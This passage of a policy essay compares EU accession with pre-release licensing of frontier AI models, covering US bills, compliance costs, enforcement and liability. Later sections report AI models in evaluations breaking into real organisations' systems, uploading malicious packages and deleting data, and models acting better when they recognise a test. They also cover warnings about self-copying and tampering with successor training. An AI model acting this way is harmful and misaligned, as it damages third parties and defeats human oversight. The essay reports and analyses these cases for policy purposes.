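3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to judge the response.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
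5. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Violating the order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

The bill's power over internal use is missing from China's rules, and perhaps from the EU's. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

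Under the bill, a developer can release a model without waiting for a verifier's approval. It must register and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model, but registration only requires details such as its owners and contacts. The regular assessments are not tied to releases, so a developer could launch two models between one report and the next. In this respect, the assessments are more like the EU's monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania after they joined than its checks before entry.

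A bad report would stop a release only if the danger was imminent. The bill fines a developer for failing to answer a report, but not for rejecting its advice. The company must publish each report with sensitive passages removed, which might put pressure on it.

The verifiers would apply a loose standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, particularly if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers.

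The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Like the state laws, the bill ties its coverage to a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the department could raise but never lower. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this and how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the system. If most of Anthropic's models stay below the threshold, as Kaplan's figures suggest, the emergency power would not cover them, however capable they were.

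The bill would also replace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would replace. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September Reuters reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and notes that the negotiators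 had published no text. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with thresholds for harm like those in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

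Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made three main criticisms:

- Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
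- The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since the draft also displaced state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim considered its provisions on company security, escapes by models and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

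Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government had suspended one of its models in June without a public explanation. Involving a court would make such an order harder to use as a punishment. But the FRONTIER Act also provides for court review, after the Secretary has acted and issued a final order. Its procedure would also become the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This arrangement seems a better balance when a model could do great damage within days.

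### Third Way's case for a decision before release

Sexton argues that the FRONTIER Act leaves out the most important step because it doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. The United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them, and Sexton wants the same for the most powerful AI models. Under this proposal, a model that failed would stay off the market, and an approved model would go first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

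Sexton suggests that either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could make the decision. CAISI would have easier access to classified information about threats, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could use the power for political purposes. Private verifiers might be faster and harder for the White House to control, but they could end up approving whatever the companies paying them submit. Sexton would accept either option as long as the checks were compulsory, thorough and predictable.

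The comparison with cars and medicines is only partly convincing. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, much as most makers of high-risk AI systems will do in the EU. Drug companies do need permission to sell a medicine, but regulators can compare clinical trial results with established practice. Third Way's plan would create the authority to refuse a model before anyone had agreed what standards it must meet.

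### When the tests run late

The proposals differ most in what they would do while the evidence is still incomplete:

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies | Unclear, though models would eventually have to pass | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department for the minimum, verifiers for the methods | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Release goes ahead |
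| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Disputed | The government | No published rule |
| Anthropic's draft | No power for the department to set one | Self-certified evaluators | A federal court, at the department's request | Release goes ahead |
| Third Way | CAISI, for safety procedures | CAISI or licensed verifiers | CAISI or the verifiers | Unclear, though decisions would have a time limit |
| FINRA, for comparison | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | FINRA | Firm waits but can demand a decision |

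Delay would favour developers under the FRONTIER Act, whereas it keeps a candidate country out of the EU and a chatbot off the Chinese market. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the department licensed one with room for new clients, so it would never begin if no suitable verifier applied. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, and the department took its full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed a verifier immediately, the largest developers would still have until about January 2029 to hire one.

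The emergency power also has tight deadlines. The Secretary's first order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the first order lapses, and the department cannot issue another without materially different facts. A late hearing could therefore allow a dangerous model to return to the market.

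A strict deadline protects developers from officials who delay without a reason, which matters because a company can lose its lead over competitors in a few months. But if a model can be released on day 30 whether or not testing is finished, testers may have to choose between a hurried approval and no result. A developer could also use up some of that time by handing over documents slowly.

FINRA's rule is a better model for pre-release tests. The applicant waits, a higher authority can force a decision, and the tester can get one limited extension for a good reason. The periods would have to be much shorter for AI. With a 30-day test and one 15-day extension, for example, a developer would have an answer within 45 days. The count could pause while the testers waited for information from the developer.

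### CAISI's budget

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The conservative America First Policy Institute proposed the same figure, as did an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation.

As a rough calculation, if each CAISI specialist cost $300,000 a year and the centre spent its entire budget on staff, it could employ 50 people. If six developers each released four important models a year and each test took 30 days, the centre would be testing about two models at any time, with 25 people on each. That might be enough for a focused test of one danger, but each group would have to cover cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and every improved version of the model. The centre would also have no money left for computing, management or research into better tests.

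By the same calculation, a budget of $100 million would pay for about 330 people. That is still small compared with the $10 billion a developer must spend over three years before the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply to it. A fee of 0.2% of such a developer's spending would raise about $7 million a year, so fifteen developers of that size, or fewer larger ones, could fund the whole budget. Congress would have to keep the fee independent of the test results.

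The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and provides no general budget for the new under secretary. It charges developers only for the cost of registration. The private verifiers would do most of the testing, but without its own experts to judge their methods and check their findings, the department would have to trust the verifiers it was supposed to supervise.

### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of 2026, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

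Democrats won both houses in November, so Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will probably still need some Republican support.

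Lawmakers who want a power to block releases could demand it in exchange for overriding some state laws. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all do this, which would give developers a single national rule. But the state laws are already in force and the federal system might take two years to start, so these lawmakers would have reason to keep the state laws until the first verifier was operating.

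Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. His June order explicitly avoided mandatory licensing. The September accord, with its outside auditors and minimum standards, came closer to the bills in Congress. Trump might find it easier to sign a law that made the accord's promises binding than one that required permission for every release.

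## Entry costs: who pays, and who wrote the rules

The EU pays part of a candidate country's bill for adopting EU law, and the country gets a vote once it joins. An AI developer would normally pay for its own tests and would gain no formal say over the rules by passing them. But the developer's bill is far smaller than the country's, and the largest developers already help write the standards.

### What EU law cost the 2004 entrants

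Environmental law was the most expensive part of the acquis for the post-communist candidates, because it required new sewage works, modern landfills and cleaner power stations. The European Commission's *The Challenge of Environmental Financing in the Candidate Countries* (2001) gives a first estimate of about €120 billion for ten countries, including Bulgaria and Romania. Later studies lowered this to between €80 billion and €110 billion, but they omitted some important new laws and, in several cases, the cost of running the new plants.

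The Commission expected the candidates to need an average of 2–3% of their gross domestic product (GDP) in the following years. The share ranged from 2% in the Czech Republic to 11% in Bulgaria. *Paying for the Green Acquis* (Hager, 2002) reports that experts had originally expected the work to take 3–4% of GDP over 20 years.

EU aid before entry came to about €6.8 billion in the 1990s and €13.2 billion in 2000–2003, according to the European Commission's *EU expenditure on enlargement (1990–2006)* (2011). FREE Policy Briefs' *Towards European Union Membership* (2025) reports that Poland received €3.5 billion under the Phare programme up to 2003, equal to 1.9% of its 2003 GDP. The EU also sent officials from member states to work inside the candidates' ministries and agencies, usually for a year. The Institute for State Effectiveness' *EU Accession* (2009) counts more than 1,100 of these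 "twinning" projects.

The aid was small beside the cost. The EU's main fund for environmental projects paid out just over €500 million a year, or about €3.5 billion from 2000 to 2006. That is 3–4% of what the candidates needed to comply with EU environmental law alone. Companies, towns and water customers had to pay much of the rest. In Bulgaria, a World Bank study assigned 46% of the investment to private companies and 43% to municipalities.

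Larger sums followed entry, with the EU committing about €40 billion to the ten new members for 2004–2006, mostly for regional development. But the EU pays out commitments only for projects that go ahead, and Mayhew (2003), in *The Financial and Budgetary Impact of Enlargement and Accession*, expected payments of €27.9 billion. The new members would pay €14.7 billion into the EU budget over the same period, leaving them a net gain of about €13 billion.

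The old members insisted that new members pay full contributions from the first day, while the new members' farmers started on 25% of the direct subsidies paid in the west. In November 2002 the candidates' finance ministers asked to phase in their contributions too, and the EU refused. Mayhew expected the costs of entry to raise the new members' public spending by 5–15% in the first year, before counting what they received.

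A candidate pays most of the cost, and in return gets money, a vote, and the cleaner rivers and safer drinking water its people would want anyway. The 2004 entrants could help negotiate the EU's 2007–2013 budget as full members, although their entry terms had already fixed some of it.

### What conformity costs a developer

The estimates for AI are rough, and most come from people who favour more testing. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what a strict draft of the AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. It assumed five extra staff working for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

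For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the total compliance cost was about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. For one trained with 10^26 operations, the investment was 33 times larger, at almost €2 billion, but compliance cost only about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The Future Society concluded that the EU could safely impose stricter rules on large models.

Thorough audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives loose estimates for different levels of assurance:

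- A limited audit, in which outsiders test the model and largely trust the company's account of itself, would cost $300,000–600,000.
- A moderate audit, in which they reproduce some of the company's tests and check its internal records, would cost $1 million or more.
- Continuous oversight at the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, though parts of it are not yet feasible.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on a different group, including small companies that sell software for hiring or credit checks. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. Germany's statistical office expected compliance to cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. On those figures, a company would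 spend about $1.1 million on one product over five years. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that such costs give companies a reason to avoid as many duties as they can while staying within the letter of the law.

Complying with California's law should cost less than any of these audits, since it mainly requires documents and incident reports, and the developers it covers already employ people who can write them.

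### The same bill for a large and a small company

Suppose a pre-release requirement costs every developer $2 million a year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a leading developer would have annual revenue of $32.6 billion. In the table below, the start-up's revenue is invented, and the middle row shows a company at California's revenue threshold.

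| Developer | Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $32.6 billion | 0.006% |
| Company at California's threshold | $500 million | 0.4% |
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% |

The start-up pays a share more than 3,000 times as large. It may also have to take engineers off its product to answer the auditors' questions, whereas the leading developer can hire a separate team.

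For the leading developer, delaying a release would cost far more than the audit. Its revenue is about $2.7 billion a month. Suppose it releases four models a year, each is its newest for three months, and each raises revenue by 10% over what the previous model would have earned. A month's delay then costs about $270 million, which is a third of what the model would have added and 135 times the yearly cost of compliance.

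That figure applies if rivals do not have to wait. If every competitor faced the same delay, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the developer would probably still earn most of the $270 million, a month later. A start-up with no earlier model to sell is worse off, because it has to pay its staff for a month while earning nothing.

The 2004 entrants had less to fear from a delay of this length. Mayhew notes that moving their entry to 1 May saved them four months of contributions to the EU budget and gave them more time to prepare.

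The time an audit takes therefore matters more than its price. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a limited audit would take a few weeks to a few months, and a moderate one months at least. If a moderate audit had to finish before each release, a developer with four models a year might not get the result for one model until the next was ready. It would be more practical to audit the company continuously and run only a short test on each new model.

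### Who counts as an applicant

The leading AI companies resemble existing EU members more than candidate countries, because they already serve more than a billion people. A pre-release requirement would apply to their next model while the current ones stayed on sale. The AI Act also favours companies already in the market, because its exemption for high-risk systems on sale before the deadline does not cover a competitor's system released a month later.

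Large companies also help write the rules. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. Of the committee's 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Consultants may work for undisclosed clients.

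The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as private, market-driven and based on consensus. Seven Commission officials could attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to. The standards bodies do have to report every six months on how they help small companies and civil society take part.

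The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews each standard before approving it, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

Good AI standards would be hard to write without the companies, because their engineers know most about the systems. EU members likewise write the laws that candidates must adopt. The difference is that those laws also bind the members, whose governments answer to voters.

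Start-ups, universities and smaller open-weight developers are closer to the position of countries applying to join the EU. They can join a standards committee in principle, but few can spare someone to attend years of meetings. Poland and Estonia gained a vote on EU rules when they joined, whereas these groups would gain no vote on the standards by meeting them.

### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

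The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some chief executives wanted regulation because it would create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. OpenAI was openly advocating licences at the time.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it. One of his examples was American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between states, had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

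Congress began to remove the board's controls in 1978, and many new airlines entered the market. They still had to pass the Federal Aviation Administration's safety checks. The rule that had kept them out required applicants to show that the public needed their service, which gave existing airlines a chance to object. An AI regulator could avoid this by judging only whether a model is safe and by giving competitors no say in individual decisions. EU enlargement lacks that protection. Greece, which was already a member, threatened to block Spain and Portugal from joining.

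The charge has weaker support in banking. The number of new American banks fell from about 100 a year to almost none after the financial crisis, and many people blamed stricter regulation. Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least 75% of the fall even without the rule changes.

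Computing power is a much higher barrier to entry at the AI frontier than any audit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3–5 billion. For a company spending $300 million on training, a $2 million compliance bill adds less than 1%. If a start-up cannot train a frontier model, the price of the tests is very unlikely to be the reason.

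The criticism is much stronger for people who modify models that others have trained. A university group might spend $100,000 adapting an open-weight model, and even the cheapest audit would cost three times as much, so most such groups would not publish their work.

Large developers have more often tried to weaken the rules than to push for the kind Andreessen feared, which only large companies could afford. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses them of watering down the EU's Code of Practice, and quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". Anthropic's draft bill would have left the US government with less power than the FRONTIER Act. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly meet even the code's most demanding requirements. The large developers'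 resistance suggests that they do not see strict rules as much of an advantage, though a company might still welcome rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors.

### Ways to lower the cost for small developers

The simplest answer is to exempt them, as American lawmakers have done with thresholds for revenue and computing power. In the example above, no company covered by California's heaviest duties would pay more than 0.4% of its revenue. But a revenue threshold also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours computing power because a company can estimate it before training begins, but advises against using it alone. Computing power is a poor guide to risk, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model.

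A government could instead pay for small developers' tests, much as the EU paid for some of the candidates' preparations. Fifty limited audits at $300,000 each would cost $15 million, as much as CAISI's yearly budget. Donors already pay for some work in this field. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, was seeking $13 million for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

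Outside funding could also make audits of large companies more independent. For its two highest levels of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for stringent safeguards, including payment by someone other than the audited company. A levy on large developers could fund both these audits and the small developers' tests.

Shared tools would reduce the work of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, so small developers don't have to build their own. Test questions are harder to share, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass. A regulator could keep some questions secret and run those tests itself. It could also lend small developers an experienced tester for a few weeks, as EU member states lent officials to candidate countries.

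Some audits may also need less access to a model's internals than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, their access to a model's internals and the number of questions they could ask. More questions and a larger network helped more than internal access when measuring a model's bias between two groups, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer that reported false answers. A regulator could therefore use cheap outside tests for some purposes and save the expensive, secure access for cases where a company might cheat. Open-weight developers have an advantage because anyone can examine their models' internals.

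The last option is to phase in the duties. When candidates asked for extra years to meet environmental laws, the Commission wanted a financing plan and intermediate targets that it could check after entry. A small AI developer could similarly begin with a short test and incident reports, then add a full audit once its revenue or number of users passed a set level. This would work for ordinary duties, but it would be a mistake to postpone a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because that danger does not depend on the developer's revenue.

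### Who pays when a developer does not conform

A country that breaks environmental law harms its own people first. The illegal dump on Crete mainly affected Cretans, and Greek taxpayers paid the fine. When an AI developer's precautions fail, most of the damage can fall on people with no connection to the company.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and Australian government websites. After the Hugging Face breach, Goyal and colleagues report, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law's narrow definition of a critical incident leaves out much of what happens during tests.

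A developer that does not pay for the damage its system does to others will spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a $1 million audit lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the developer $20 million and outsiders $500 million. On average the audit saves the developer only $200,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. But it saves outsiders $5 million, which makes it well worth requiring.

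Insurance could shift some of this cost back to the developer. Fortune reports that Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, sees insurers as one possible source of pressure for audits. But Anthropic warns in its filing to go public that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Victims or taxpayers would bear whatever the developer and its insurers could not pay.

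The EU's reasons for helping poor countries pay for sewage works do not apply to companies that earn billions of dollars a month. Even in 2001, the Commission wanted polluters to pay as much of the cost as possible. Large developers can pay for their own tests and contribute to the cost of smaller developers' tests. There is a good case for helping small developers pay, but little reason to exempt them from testing if their models could do as much harm as a large company's.

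## Enforcement: what can be withheld, and from whom

The EU can keep a country out by doing nothing, because a candidate that fails the conditions stays outside until the existing members sign a treaty with it. A government that wants to stop the release of an AI model has to act, since the developer already has the model and the computers to run it, and can offer it to the public the same day unless a law forbids this. The government therefore needs the legal power to block a release, a way to discover violations, and penalties larger than the developer's gain from breaking the rule.

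Under the external incentives model, a developer complies when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the cost of complying. The leading developer has $32.6 billion in yearly revenue, and a month's delay might cost it $270 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $980 million, so the developer would gain by skipping a month-long test if it put its chance of getting caught below about 28%. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

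An unauthorised release is easy to detect, since a company has to advertise a model to sell it, but a suppressed test result or a reckless internal experiment is much harder to detect. Governments can withhold some benefits without a ban, above all their own contracts, but a developer with a large private business could do without them.

### A decision that has to be repeated

Accession settles a country's status for decades, but a developer may replace its best model several times a year, and each new one can behave differently. Anthropic tested several models on a hacking exercise it had built so that a model could solve it only by attacking systems outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The update seems to have made the model safer, but a regulator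 that had checked only Mythos 5 could not have known that, and would not notice if the next update undid the improvement.

A product can also change while its model stays the same. An AI agent combines a model with software that gives it tools and instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that better software of this kind could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer could therefore turn an approved model into a more dangerous product without a new test. A rule like FINRA's on material changes would have to cover this software as well as the model.

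Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

### Switching off a service and recalling weights

The EU sets its conditions before entry partly because it has little power over a country afterwards. This reason is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch the model off at any time and a government with the legal power can order the developer to do so. In June an American directive effectively suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide, whereas the EU never managed to suspend Hungary's vote. After release, officials also have evidence of how people use the model.

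The government's control over such a model still weakens with time. Once hospitals and banks depend on it, switching it off also causes harm, so officials may hesitate. They could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. A thief could also copy the weights, and the developer would then no longer control every copy.

Publishing a model's weights is more final than admitting a country to the EU. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. If researchers discovered a much more dangerous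 ability, Moonshot could shut down its own service but not the copies that others had downloaded. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

For twelve days, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro was available but its weights were not, and Moonshot could still have withdrawn it. A government could require an interval like this, preferably of several months, before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. Outsiders would then have time to find dangerous abilities while the developer could still act on them.

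A rule requiring developers to meet safety standards before release would work only where the government has authority over the developer. Only the EU can grant EU membership, but an American who wants a capable open-weight model can download a Chinese one. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China, where the filing rules do not mention weights. A criminal would ignore an American ban on downloading them. An American rule could still slow the spread of abilities that only American developers' models have, but doing more would take an agreement with China.

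### Harm before release

Several models caused harm in 2026 before or outside any release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that customers' versions have.

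- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.
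- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence to make the simulation less believable, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that the target was real. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide anything, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release audits had not revealed a problem this serious, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

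A pre-release requirement would demand tests like these. A government that ordered more of them without regulating how developers run them could cause more break-ins. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. Official testers need rules too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online.

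OpenAI had similar problems on a larger scale. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. It is unclear from that number how many did any damage, but OpenAI was worried enough to pause training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

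Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A check at release would also come too late to stop two things Apollo warns a model could do while in internal use: start running unauthorised copies of itself, or tamper with the training of its successor.

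Some developers may stop releasing their strongest models. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

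If regulators controlled only release, a company whose model failed the standards could still use it for its own research without official oversight. That use is valuable. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). A developer that already benefits from its model this way has less reason to make expensive changes to win approval than a candidate country does.

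A government would do better to attach different conditions to different steps:

| Step | Main danger | Can the developer reverse the step? | Useful condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without safeguards | The model reaches real systems | It can stop the test, but the damage remains | Isolated computers and live monitoring |
| Internal use | Sabotage, escape or theft of the weights | Usually, if it notices in time | Outside evaluators and searchable records |
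| Release as a service | Misuse by customers | Yes | Tests, incident reports and a power to suspend |
| Publication of weights | Misuse of copies that nobody controls | No | The strictest tests, after a period without published weights |

### Paying for harm afterwards

A government could also let developers decide for themselves and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, analysed when this works better than safety rules. A company that expects to pay for accidents will buy every precaution that saves it more in damages than it costs, so officials do not have to choose the precautions. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that decide between the two methods:

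- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability has the advantage when companies understand their activities better than officials do, since officials might demand the wrong precautions.
- **Ability to pay.** A company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. Shavell later discussed this as the "judgment-proof problem".
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it.
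- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas regulators also have to check companies that would never have caused any.

The second and third factors matter most for a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, so the precaution is worth $1 billion to society. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would save an average of $100 million by taking the precaution. If victims had a 40% chance of winning their case, the saving would fall to $40 million, and the developer would not buy the precaution. With the same chance of losing in court, a start-up that could pay at most $100 million would save $40,000.

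The same developer has much better incentives to prevent smaller accidents. It could easily compensate the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered, and that company knows whom to sue because Anthropic notified everyone affected. For accidents of this size, liability has several advantages over a pre-release test. It applies during testing and internal use as well as after release. It also does not depend on a regulator foreseeing the danger. Anthropic's own tests missed these incidents, and an official test might have too. A harmless model would reach the market without delay, and nobody would have to agree on a pass mark. Courts could also respond to each new kind of accident without waiting for lawmakers to amend a standard.

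Liability also has weaknesses when the harm is less than catastrophic. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer will argue that the criminal is responsible, and the hospital may never learn which model was used. If the model's weights were published, the defendant might be the original developer, whoever modified the model, or whoever ran it. A lawsuit can take years, and the company may train several more models in that time.

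Developers know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability over regulation. But their advantage is smaller than in most industries, because the incidents surprised the developers too, and governments may know more about who wants to build a biological weapon. Administrative cost is also less of an obstacle to regulation than usual, because only a few companies train frontier models. Checking all of them would be affordable, though not on CAISI's current budget.

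Shavell thought that activities with serious hazards for health or the environment needed direct controls. In the companion paper *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability gives a weaker incentive to those who might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

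For frontier models, this supports binding rules for the few dangers that could bankrupt a developer and liability for the rest. It also means passing a government test should not protect a developer from lawsuits. If it did, a company that knew of a danger the test had missed would have little financial reason to fix it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

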